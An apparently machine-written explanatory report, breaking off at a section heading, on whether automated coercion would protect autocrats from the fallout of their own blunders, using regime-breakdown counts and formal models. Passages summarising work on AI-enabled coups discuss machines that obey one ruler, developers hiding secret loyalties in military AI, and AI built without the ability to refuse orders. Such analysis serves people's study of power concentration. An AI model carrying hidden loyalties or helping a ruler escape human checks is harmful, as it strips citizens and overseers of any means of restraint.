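# Would a ruler's catastrophic mistake still end a regime whose coercion is automated?

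## How a ruler's blunder can end a regime

An autocracy is a country whose leaders did not win power in a reasonably fair and competitive election. Voters cannot remove such leaders for a disastrous decision, but disasters have still brought some of them down. Lost wars, famines and bankruptcies have sometimes led soldiers, officials or ordinary people to stop doing what the ruler needed them to do. Surveillance software, armed drones and AI systems could take over part of that work. Whether a ruler's mistakes would then still endanger him depends on how mistakes endangered rulers in the past.

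Some regimes have fallen after a ruler's blunder, but others have survived. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982, mistakenly believing that Britain would not respond with force. Its troops surrendered on 14 June. Three days later the other officers in the ruling junta removed the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, and an elected civilian held the office by the end of the following year. The Greek junta fell faster. It backed a coup in Cyprus on 15 July 1974, Turkey invaded the island, and a civilian prime minister was sworn in in Athens on 24 July. But Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years after losing Kuwait in 1991, and North Korea's ruling family kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

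The size of the loss does not explain the difference. The Falklands war lasted ten weeks and left the Argentine mainland under Argentine control. Galtieri said he lost power because "the army did not give me the political support to continue".

A blunder here means a decision by the ruler that causes a large, visible loss. Autocrats are particularly prone to blunders because of what political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that the ablest subordinates are also the best placed to mount a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre ones. As a result, their states make poor decisions and handle crises badly.

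Visibility matters because people who want a ruler gone seldom dare to act alone. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, describe how an economic crisis can threaten a government. Opponents and supporters both lose income, which gives both a grievance. The government loses revenue, so the ruler has less to spend on social programmes and on patronage, the jobs and favours that buy loyalty. And because a crisis is sudden and public, it can show each discontented person that others have the same reason to act at the same moment. A lost war plausibly works in much the same way, except that many of the people it angers are armed.

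### Leaders, regimes and the coercive core

A ruler's fall and a regime's end are separate events. A regime is the set of rules, together with the group of people, that decides who rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, count unwritten rules as well as written ones, since many dictatorships keep democratic institutions for show. They limit the group to the small circle that actually makes the most important decisions, which excludes most members of a ruling party. Leader removal means that the person in charge loses office, and regime breakdown means that the rules and the group that selected that person go too.

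Egypt's regime survived the loss of its leader in 1981. Islamist gunmen assassinated President Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending the secular regime he led, but Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group went on governing by the same basic rules. This is the more common outcome. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 ended the regime. Iran followed the pattern in 2026. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader a week after a strike killed his father. By December he was consolidating his power, according to Azizi (2026) in *Tehran Games*.

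In Argentina, Galtieri fell sixteen months before the regime did. The junta had already removed one president, General Roberto Viola, in December 1981 over an economic crisis and replaced him with Galtieri. After the defeat in the Falklands, it removed Galtieri too, and another general soon succeeded him. The regime ended with the election of October 1983, which a civilian opponent won. The generals let him take office.

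That is one of the endings Geddes and colleagues recognise. They also count a regime as ended when a coup, uprising, civil war or invasion replaces it with a government that chooses leaders differently, or when the ruling group itself changes the rules so much that leaders come from a different pool of people. Scholars can disagree over how large the change has to be. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the two Pahlavi shahs, from 1925 to 1979, as a single regime, but Djuve and colleagues split the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and at the coup of 1953, which ousted an elected prime minister with real power and left the shah ruling in person.

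How likely a regime is to fall with its leader depends on how many people share power. Where a party, a royal family or an officer corps chooses the leader, it can replace him and carry on. In what Geddes and colleagues call personalist dictatorships, where one man has discretion over policy and appointments, leaders and regimes fall at similar rates. If that pattern held under automation, a ruler who used machines to govern without colleagues would lose the people who might save the regime by replacing him. This is an inference, since none of the 280 regimes in their data had automated its government.

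A ruler in trouble depends most on his coercive core, the units and agencies he turns to as a last resort to use force at home. These are typically a guard force near the capital, the secret police, and a few trusted army or riot-police units. The core is usually much smaller than the army, so a regime can lose an army abroad and still have enough loyal men to hold the capital. But if the ruler's guards step aside, a large army at the border is little help to him.

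### Five channels from blunder to breakdown

This section considers five channels through which a ruler's blunder can lead to regime breakdown. They differ in who has to act, or stop acting, before a loss brings down the regime.

Officers can overthrow the ruler or decline to defend him. A coup needs few active participants, sometimes only the commanders of the units nearest the capital, if the rest of the armed forces stay out of it. Refusal can also start among ordinary soldiers, as it did in Petrograd in 1917, when troops refused to keep firing at crowds.

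In **elite abandonment**, the ruler loses the support of ministers, party chiefs, provincial bosses, rich backers and sometimes relatives. A few dozen defectors may be enough to end the regime, but they have to abandon its rules as well as the ruler. If they pick a new leader from among themselves and keep the rules, the regime survives. In Tunisia in 2011, weeks of protest drove President Zine Ben Ali abroad, and military and civilian elites who had supported him then cooperated in a move towards democracy.

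A **mass revolt** takes far more people. Many thousands have to strike, march or occupy public buildings despite the risk, and the police and soldiers facing them have to hold back, change sides or be too few to stop them. Hunger or a lost war may bring people into the streets, but it does not determine how the police and soldiers respond.

**Foreign conquest** can end a regime if another state has the strength to defeat its forces and the will to keep fighting until the government is gone. Britain retook the Falkland Islands in 1982 and stopped there, which left the junta's fate to Argentines. Conquest is easier when defenders desert or surrender, but a strong enough invader can win without that, so conquest can in principle end a regime even if no one inside the country is disloyal.

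**Fiscal ruin.** Lenders, taxpayers or foreign customers stop supplying money, and the ruler can no longer pay his soldiers, officials and allies. The regime falls only if those people then stop serving him, so bankruptcy tends to end regimes through the other channels. Djuve and colleagues sort regime endings into categories that include coups, uprisings, civil wars and wars between states, but they have no category for insolvency. They treat economic trouble, in the form of slow or negative growth, as a possible cause of any of these endings.

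Regimes often collapse through more than one process. A revolt may convince officers that the ruler is finished and lead them to remove him in a coup. Djuve and colleagues allow for this by recording the most important process behind each breakdown and, separately, every process that contributed to it.

How automation affects a channel depends on whether the channel requires people inside the country to withdraw their cooperation, that is, to stop obeying, working for, paying or fighting for the regime. If it does, the effect also depends on which people must withdraw and how many. A ruler who replaces ten thousand soldiers with machines and two hundred technicians has removed most of the possible mutineers, but each technician may now be able to do more harm than any of the soldiers could.

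### Three degrees of automation

Automated coercion means that machines do the surveillance, policing and fighting, and that few people, if any, are in a position to refuse an order. States can automate coercion to different degrees.

Autocracies already use machines for surveillance. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls AI a crucial tool of repression because of its scale, speed and efficiency, though activists also use it to organise. Some of these systems monitor the state's own employees. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*,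 expects less resistance of this kind in future because autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out officials who stall, leak or refuse to comply, unless democracies put new legal obstacles in the way.

Surveillance also has limits. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Lian points out that any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. Somebody must also act on a correct warning, and Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. So where machines only watch, all five channels still depend on the same people, but plotters face a higher risk of discovery before they can act together.

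Enforcement is only partly automated so far. Armed drones already fight in wars, but people direct, arm and repair them. At home, human police and soldiers still do most of the work of arresting dissidents and clearing squares, and it is their disobedience that Lian has in mind. Command is a further obstacle to automation, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, questions whether the Chinese military can keep its long-standing assurance that officers will remain indispensable. Large numbers of reliable enforcing machines would remove the soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd, but without further advances the regime would still need operators, mechanics and programmers.

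No fully automated regime exists, meaning one in which coercion, administration, production and repair need almost no human labour. Some governments have announced plans to automate part of their administration. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These plans cover office work, but an armed force also needs mines, power stations and repair shops. Gunitsky expects that, for the foreseeable future, engineers and data scientists will still have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, which would leave the ruler dependent on a smaller group whose work he cannot judge. But a prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky that the systems would soon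 be fully autonomous. It matters who is right, because a ruler who still needs a hundred engineers is in a different position from one who needs nobody.

Nobody has built a fully automated regime, so the evidence about one is indirect. Researchers can use theory to work out what a ruler would still need from other people if machines did most of their jobs, and they can measure how much human labour today's automated forces use. Counts of regime endings, and statistical studies of leaders who lost wars or came under sanctions, give some idea of how often the channels have operated. Case histories show who disobeyed, in what order and why. Scenarios are more speculative because they involve machines that do not yet exist. The historical evidence is limited because every recorded collapse happened to a regime whose soldiers, police and officials were people, and collecting more of it would not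 remove that limit. The rate at which defeated dictators have lost power comes from rulers whose guards could change their minds, so applying it to a ruler guarded by machines requires a separate argument about why those earlier rulers fell.

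## Theories of why rulers need cooperation and what machines would change

Most theories of why rulers fall start from how little a ruler can do alone. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie wrote in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and gets all the others he uses from the people he oppresses. He argued that they do not have to attack the tyrant, because he will fall if they stop serving him. He thought they seldom stop because a great many of them would lose something if the tyrant fell. Five or six men profit directly from the tyrant's favour, six hundred profit from them, and six thousand profit from the six hundred.

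The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). In Sharp's account, a ruler's power comes from his authority, the people who help him, their skills, their habits of obedience, the property and money he controls, and his ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, including punishment, which police officers and soldiers have to carry out. Sharp concluded that organised strikes, boycotts and disobedience could bring down a dictatorship, and a blunder would give many people a reason to begin. His theory is less useful for working out how many people must stop cooperating, or which ones. Other scholars have used mathematical models to work that out.

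### What loyalty costs a ruler

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors proposed one such model in 2003. In it, the selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's supporters, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. The winning coalition is about half the voters in a democracy, but may be a handful of people out of thousands in a personal dictatorship.

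*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) presents a simplified version of selectorate theory. Suppose the government has $1,000,000 to spend, the selectorate has 1,000 members and the ruler needs the support of 100 of them. A challenger must win over at least one of those 100. He can promise 100 backers at most $10,000 each, but once in power he may replace some of them with people he likes better. Each backer has only a one in ten chance of keeping a place, so the promise is worth $1,000. The ruler can match it by paying each supporter $1,000, which leaves him $900,000. If he needs only ten supporters, he still pays each $1,000 and keeps $990,000. In general, with revenue R, a selectorate of size S and a coalition of size W, he pays each supporter R/S and keeps R(1 − W/S).

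A blunder that halves the revenue does not unseat this ruler, because it also halves what a challenger can promise. He is in danger only if supporters expect the challenger to have far more money, perhaps because foreign lenders would return under a new government. If the example is extended to a ruler with 100 supporters, a challenger would need more than ten times the ruler's revenue, and with ten supporters, more than a hundred times. Real rulers are less secure than this because an unpaid soldier can go home, whereas in the simplified model a supporter who leaves gets nothing unless the challenger rewards him.

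Supporters also have to believe that the ruler will keep his promises once the danger has passed, and no court in a dictatorship can force him to. Carles Boix and Milan Svolik argue that legislatures help because supporters who meet there can check whether the ruler is sharing the spoils as he agreed. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model by the economist Roger Myerson. A ruler faces two challenges in succession and needs help from two notables. He is certain to survive a challenge if both help and certain to fall if neither does. Suppose that he has a 70% chance of surviving if only one helps, that helping costs a notable 8 each time, and that the ruler's surviving both challenges is worth 10 to each notable and 15 to him. Helping both times costs each notable 16, so each needs a payment of 6 after the first challenge to make it worthwhile.

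If the ruler pays both notables, he keeps 3. If he cheats one, that notable will not help again, but the ruler can expect 4.5 (70% of 15, minus one payment of 6). So he cheats, and notables who foresee this will not help him in the first place. Suppose instead that they sit on a council where each can see whether he has paid the other. If he cheats one, both walk out and he gets nothing, so he pays them both. Giving supporters the means to abandon him together can therefore make a ruler safer. A blunder can still break the arrangement. If it cut the value of his survival to each notable from 10 to 7, they would lose more than they gained by helping him against the second challenge, and both would leave.

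Elites can also combine against a ruler who is stronger than any of them. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any group can purge the rest if its combined power is greater. The three weaker members have a combined power of 12, so they can remove the strongest. They have good reason to, because if they purged one of their own first, he could defeat the other two. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what happened to Lavrentii Beria, whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death.

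### Soldiers who repress for the ruler

Soldiers pose a particular problem for a ruler because they are armed. In most dictatorships the police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the numbers and equipment to suppress several tens of thousands of protesters, so the ruler needs the army for that. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that the resources that let an army crush the opposition also let it turn on the ruler. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a despot might drive his subjects like beasts but must have "led his mamelukes, or praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion". Egyptian sultans relied on soldiers called mamelukes, and Roman emperors relied on praetorians.

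Tunisia's presidents protected themselves from coups by keeping their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. This left the army with little stake in the regime, and when protests overwhelmed the police in 2011, its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied President Ben Ali's order to help the police. Egypt's army had been central to the regime since 1952 and had privileges to protect. It abandoned President Mubarak in 2011, apparently calculating that it could keep those privileges under a new government. In Syria, the ruling family had filled key posts with fellow Alawis, members of a religious minority. Svolik argues that these officers had reason to fight for the regime because they feared falling with it.

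*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) predicts that military intervention in politics is most likely when the threat of mass opposition is moderate, and data from many countries support the prediction. A ruler who faces little opposition can do without the army, and one who faces a great deal has to give the generals whatever they ask. When opposition is moderate, the ruler and the generals test how far they can push each other, and sometimes one side pushes too far. In 1998 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was popular enough to force out the head of the army. The next year, after defeat by India in the Kargil war and with his popularity waning, he tried to dismiss the successor, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed him. Sharif was elected, but an autocrat who needs his army after a blunder has to bargain with it in much the same way.

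Secret police create a similar problem. According to *Preventive Repression* (2018), another formal analysis, the agencies that stop opponents from organising can use their position for corruption or to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

### How a revolt spreads

Whether soldiers ever have to choose depends on how many people protest. Most people will join a dangerous protest only if enough others have already joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before that person does, and shows that how many people join depends heavily on the exact mix of thresholds in the crowd.

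In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still riots, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but the second has only one rioter.

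In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

A blunder can restart the stalled riot. Suppose a bread shortage makes everyone a little angrier, so that each person needs to see one fewer rioter before joining. The two people who had been waiting for two rioters now join after one, which brings in the next person, and so on until all 100 are rioting. This happens without anyone becoming a radical, and the average threshold falls only from about 50 to about 49.

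Granovetter's model probably exaggerates how much one missing person matters, so a ruler cannot count on a missing threshold to stop a revolt. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people sometimes join a little before their threshold or hold back a little after it. At one level of this randomness, a person with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining a single rioter. Adding the randomness made outcomes much more predictable, and large groups could revolt even when nobody had a threshold of 0.

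People also have to guess how many others would join, and in a dictatorship they guess badly. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains this by separating what people think from what they say. Publicly supporting the government brings rewards, and opposing it brings punishment while the opposition looks weak. Most people put up with the discomfort of hiding their views, so a widely hated government can look secure. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the shah left the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

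In Kuran's model, people choose sides partly by how large they expect the opposition to be. A public blunder raises those expectations because everyone knows that everyone else has noticed it. If the ruler hid a loss of the same size, it might anger the people it hurt, but none of them would know how many others were angry.

### Why autocrats make so many blunders

Rulers cause some of these disasters themselves by trading competence for loyalty when they choose advisers. In a model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a perceptive adviser is dangerous because he can tell when the ruler is weak enough for him to gain from betrayal. A less perceptive adviser is worse at judging this, which makes him safer but also worse at warning the ruler of real threats.

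Rulers also trade competence for loyalty in their armed forces. Saddam Hussein staffed his security services mostly with men from around his home town, Tikrit, and Muammar Qaddafi gave Libya's most sensitive security posts to relatives and fellow tribesmen. Such coup-proofing narrows the pool of talent and can leave a ruler with an army that is loyal but poor at fighting, which he may not discover until he has started a war.

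Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, reports that democracies have tended to choose their wars more carefully than autocracies. One explanation is that opponents of a war can speak openly and voters can punish a leader who loses it. An autocrat hears fewer objections, though he may have more to fear from defeat. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans built this last point into a formal model of how leaders choose between war and peace.

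AI might reduce the number of blunders as well as their consequences. Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that it offers autocrats two ways around the trade-off between competence and loyalty. They can use it to watch able subordinates more closely, or replace them with competent software that has no ambitions. Neither would stop a ruler from rejecting good advice. Officials also sometimes stall a foolish order or carry it out halfway, so a ruler whose machines obeyed at once could do more damage with a bad idea.

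### Revolutions that begin with a failing state

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a comparison of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that the collapse of the state allowed mass revolt, rather than resulting from it. In her account, each government came under pressure from richer or militarily stronger states. It needed more revenue and deeper reforms to compete, but the upper classes could obstruct them, or the economy was too backward to bear the strain. The administration and army then broke down, and peasants with long-standing grievances could revolt because nobody was able to stop them.

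Skocpol thought popular anger mattered less than the condition of the state. A government could lose most of its legitimacy, she wrote, and still be safe from mass revolt as long as its coercive organisations held together. The decisive actors in her theory are landowners who block a tax, officials who stop administering, soldiers whose units dissolve, and the foreign governments whose competition started the crisis.

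### The claim that AI ends the dependence

These theories all assume that people carry out the ruler's orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could make this assumption false. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI systems that could do those jobs might obey a single person. A ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, and later replace even the allies who had helped him gain power.

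Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They do not think a ruler would need to automate the whole army. Small forces have carried out successful coups when other units stayed out of the way: 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. By the same reasoning, a ruler who replaced only the core of his forces with machines might survive the desertion of most of his army, provided the deserters did not march on the capital.

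*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which a human security apparatus restrains a government. If the government mistreats the security forces or the part of the population they come from, they can turn on it or let others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. A ruler who gave human generals command of robot infantry would no longer face conscripts who refuse to fire at a crowd, but the generals could still join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints, and say it may also predict unrest early enough for the state to stop it.

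Mass armies once gave ordinary people a different kind of leverage. Governments that needed millions of willing soldiers often extended the vote in return, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Von Knebel argues that automated forces would end this need for citizen soldiers and make revolts easier to suppress. But rulers might again have reason to fear their own population if autonomous weapons became cheap enough for rebels to acquire. The argument mainly concerns why rulers share power, so it bears only indirectly on whether they survive a disaster.

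Machines have already replaced a few people who might have disobeyed. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, who worked for Russian state television, interrupted a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign. According to Gunitsky, Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are not real people and noted with approval that the police will never search their homes.

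A machine could also refuse an order if its makers trained it to. Davidson and colleagues recommend building military AI that follows the law and will not assist a coup, and they expect the public in democracies to press for this. An autocrat who bought or built such systems would have good reason to leave out the training to refuse, and in many autocracies he could instead change the law that the systems follow.

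### Which theories the claim defeats

Robot police alone would not refute Sharp's theory, because the ability to punish is only one of the sources of power he listed. A regime with automated police but human miners, dockers and electricians could still face a general strike. The strikers would be weaker than before, though, because the regime could punish them without needing soldiers to do it. Sharp's argument fails completely only if machines also do the strikers' work.

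The winning coalition model can accommodate automation without changing its logic. As machines take over the work of supporters, W falls and the ruler keeps more of the revenue. If W reached zero, a challenger would have nobody to recruit. But the price of loyalty depends on the ratio of W to S, so a smaller coalition doesn't always cost less. Suppose the ruler needs 20 technicians and only 25 people in the country can do the job. A challenger would have to keep most of the 20, which makes his promises to them believable, and the ruler would have to spend 80% of his revenue to outbid the challenger. Relying on technicians could therefore be expensive for as long as the ruler needed them.

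Power-sharing is more fragile. In the example of the two notables, the threat to walk out works because neither would help the ruler alone. A 70% chance of a reward worth 10 is worth 7 on average, less than the 8 each would lose by helping. If machines raised the ruler's chance of surviving with one notable to 90%, the average reward would rise to 9. Each would then go on helping even if the other left, and they could no longer punish him together for cheating. Among the four rivals with power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, automated forces that raised the strongest man's power from 10 to 13 would let him purge the other three, whose combined power is 12. After a blunder, every member of the elite might want the ruler gone but have no means to remove him.

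Svolik's dilemma would disappear if the machines had no interests and only the ruler could command them. Ben Ali could then have had a force strong enough to clear the streets without relying on a general, such as Ammar, who could defy him. But a developer might hide secret loyalties in the machines, which would bring the dilemma back in another form.

Automated coercion could remove the safety in numbers that some theories of revolt rely on. Granovetter reasoned that rioting becomes safer as a riot grows, because the police can catch a smaller share of the participants. A hundred officers who can each make one arrest will catch one in ten of a crowd of 1,000, but only one in a hundred of a crowd of 10,000. Software that recognised every face and froze every participant's bank account could punish nearly everyone in either crowd. People who were waiting for a crowd large enough to protect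 them would then never join, however badly the ruler had blundered, and only those willing to accept punishment would protest.

Automation could also prevent a mass protest from bringing down the regime. Kuran gives each person's public stance a weight, larger for a lieutenant in the capital than for a peasant in a remote village, and assumes that the weighted balance of opinion decides who holds power. If machines replaced the lieutenant and the peasant's labour, both weights could fall towards zero, and nearly the whole population might then declare its opposition without changing who governed. If only surveillance were automated, protest might instead become more persuasive to the human officers still facing the crowd. In a model by Ruth Kricheli and colleagues, repression makes protest less likely but more effective when it happens, because protesting despite the danger shows how strongly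 people oppose the regime.

Part of Skocpol's theory would hold even under full automation, because a ruler who automates coercion still has ambitious foreign rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to be one of the main reasons states adopt AI, so an automated regime would probably face automated enemies. Qaddafi's fall suggests how much outside force can matter. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but a commentator whom von Knebel quotes observed that it still took NATO air power to bring Qaddafi down in 2011.

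The later steps of Skocpol's argument are less likely to hold if coercion is automated. In the three revolutions she studied, outside pressure did most of its damage indirectly, through upper classes who resisted reform and armies that fell apart. An automated state might not need landowners' cooperation to collect taxes, and might lose a war without facing a mutiny. To bring down the regime, foreign powers would then have to destroy its machines or cut off the money, fuel and parts that keep them running.

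In these models, the effect of automation depends on how many people the automated forces need and how easily a ruler could replace them. The models show what follows if a ruler needs ten supporters instead of a hundred, or has a 90% chance of surviving without one of his notables, but only observation of real automated forces can supply the actual numbers. Theorists also disagree about the order of events when past regimes collapsed. Kuran and Skocpol, for example, give the crowd and the army different roles in Russia in 1917. If the Russian army yielded because the crowd had grown so large, a modern ruler would want machines that could disperse crowds of any size. If the army was already disintegrating after years of war, machines that could not mutiny might have been enough to save the tsar.

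## Counts of how regimes have ended since 1789

Two research teams have listed regimes and recorded how each one ended, so we can count how often soldiers, crowds or invaders directly brought one down. Djuve and colleagues compiled the longer list, the Historical Regimes Data, which covers 1789 to 2016 and includes more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities (sovereign states, colonies and semi-autonomous territories). The total had passed 2,000 by the time they published the work in a journal in 2020.

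Geddes and colleagues' list is shorter but more relevant to this question. It covers only autocracies in countries with more than a million people, from 1946 to 2010. Of its 280 regimes, 226 had ended by 2010 and 54 were still in power.

The two teams define a regime in nearly the same way, but Djuve and colleagues divide history more finely. For the years both lists cover, they find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. Djuve and colleagues count General Alberto Natusch's sixteen-day rule of Bolivia in 1979 as a regime. They also record a new regime when a country with competitive elections extends the vote from men to all adults. Many of the regime endings they record therefore don't involve a ruler losing power.

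### Which endings are most common

Coders read histories of each country and chose the main process behind each ending from thirteen types. A fourteenth category is for regimes that still exist. The most common type is a change that the regime's own leaders directed without liberalising politics, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, merging two monarchies, rewriting the rules of succession or granting a colony self-rule. Military coups are almost as common, and coups rank first if those by civilians, such as palace coups and plots within a ruling party, are included.

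Liberalisation guided by the regime's leaders ranks third. Defeat in a war between states ranks fourth, followed by other foreign interventions, coups by civilians, popular uprisings, self-coups (in which a sitting leader overrides the rules to extend his power) and civil wars.

About 170 regimes, roughly 9% of the total, still existed when the data end. That group ranks just below the four most common endings, so each of those four must account for more than about 9% of regimes, and each of the other endings for less. The table sorts the endings by whether people inside the country have to stop cooperating with the regime, and omits a small residual category.

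| How the regime ended | Share of regimes, 1789–2016 | Must insiders withdraw cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | More than 9% | Yes: officers |
| Coup by civilians | Less than 9% | Yes: ministers, courtiers or party chiefs |
| Popular uprising | Less than 9% | Yes: the public, and usually police and soldiers |
| Liberalisation that leaders did not guide | Less than 9% | Yes: officials or soldiers who stop upholding the old rules |
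| Guided liberalisation; other guided change | More than 9% each | Mixed: leaders act, but often under pressure |
| Civil war | Less than 9% | Mixed: rebels can win by fighting or through desertions |
| Assassination of the leader | Less than 9% | Mixed: the killer may be an insider or a stranger |
| Defeat in a war between states | More than 9% | No, if the enemy is strong enough |
| Other foreign intervention | Less than 9% | No, if the foreign power is strong enough |
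| Self-coup; natural death of the leader | Less than 9% each | No |

The sorting is this report's own, and some endings don't fit it well. In 1903, for example, army officers killed King Alexander of Serbia, and a rival dynasty took the throne. Djuve and colleagues class this as an assassination, but the killers were men the king relied on, and he would have been safer from them if his palace had had no human officers.

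Guided changes are the largest uncertainty because they are so numerous. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) explains that leaders often make them in response to protest, and that protest more often leads to a guided change than topples a regime directly. In Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda faced growing opposition after years of economic crisis and allowed multiparty elections in 1991. A ruler in his position who had reliable machines to put down protest would have had less reason to give way. But the category also includes colonies that became independent and kingdoms that merged by agreement, where automated police might have made no difference.

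### Autocracies since 1946

Conquest alone has hardly ever ended an autocracy since the Second World War. Geddes and colleagues attribute only three of the 226 endings, just over 1%, to foreign occupation alone: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Their count excludes cases in which foreign troops fought beside domestic opponents, so it should arguably exclude Afghanistan too, where opposition fighters took Kabul with American air support. In nearly all the other cases, people inside the country helped bring down the regime or its leaders agreed to change the rules.

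How often regimes ended by coercion depended on the kind of regime. Geddes and colleagues call an ending coerced if it came through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion, and uncoerced if it came through an election or a change of rules by insiders. More than 80% of the endings of personalist dictatorships were coerced, as were more than 60% of the endings of dominant-party regimes, but only a minority of the endings of military regimes. Military regimes were short-lived, with about a 13% chance of ending in any given year compared with about 2% for monarchies, but officers were more willing than other autocrats to negotiate their departure.

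Personalist rulers have good reason to hold on to power. After losing office, 69% of them went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy replaced a personalist regime, only 36% of the former leaders avoided all three. A strong party or a professional army can protect a former leader after a transition, but personalist regimes usually lack both.

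A ruler who governed through machines would probably resemble a personalist dictator more than the head of a junta. If so, going by these figures, he would be unlikely to negotiate his way out after a disaster, and his opponents would need force to remove him. If machines also prevented coups and put down uprisings, such a regime could fall mainly through insurgency or invasion. This assumes that personalist rulers would still refuse to bargain once they felt safe from their own guards.

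### How the mix has changed

The different kinds of ending have come in waves. Endings through war between states were most frequent around the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and again in the 1940s, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. Endings through coups peaked in the 1960s and 1970s but were also frequent in the 1840s and 1850s and in the 1930s. Endings through uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and rose almost as high again in the decade before 2016.

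Regimes also broke down far more often in some periods than in others. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, and nearly as many did in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% broke down each year. A statistical search for turning points found two long periods of frequent breakdown, 1798 to 1881 and 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer one. Since the mid-1990s, according to Djuve, more than half of all regime endings have been changes led by the people already in power.

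Counts of leaders show a similar pattern for coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, looked at how autocrats lost office up to 2012, whether or not their regimes fell with them. Military coups removed almost half of those who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% in the last decade of the data. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4% during the Cold War to 12% after it, and to a quarter in 2010–2012.

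That last figure covers only three years, which included the Arab uprisings, so it may reflect one wave of protest more than a lasting trend. Coups have also returned since then, with soldiers seizing power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think coups declined partly because military regimes, which usually replace their leaders by coup, became rarer. Such regimes were 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10% when they wrote. Western governments had also begun to suspend aid after coups against elected governments. Revolts became easier to organise because social media let people show their discontent and see that others shared it, although the same technology helps rulers track opponents. None of these explanations involves soldiers becoming less important to the outcome of a coup or a revolt.

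### Economic crises and the endings they bring

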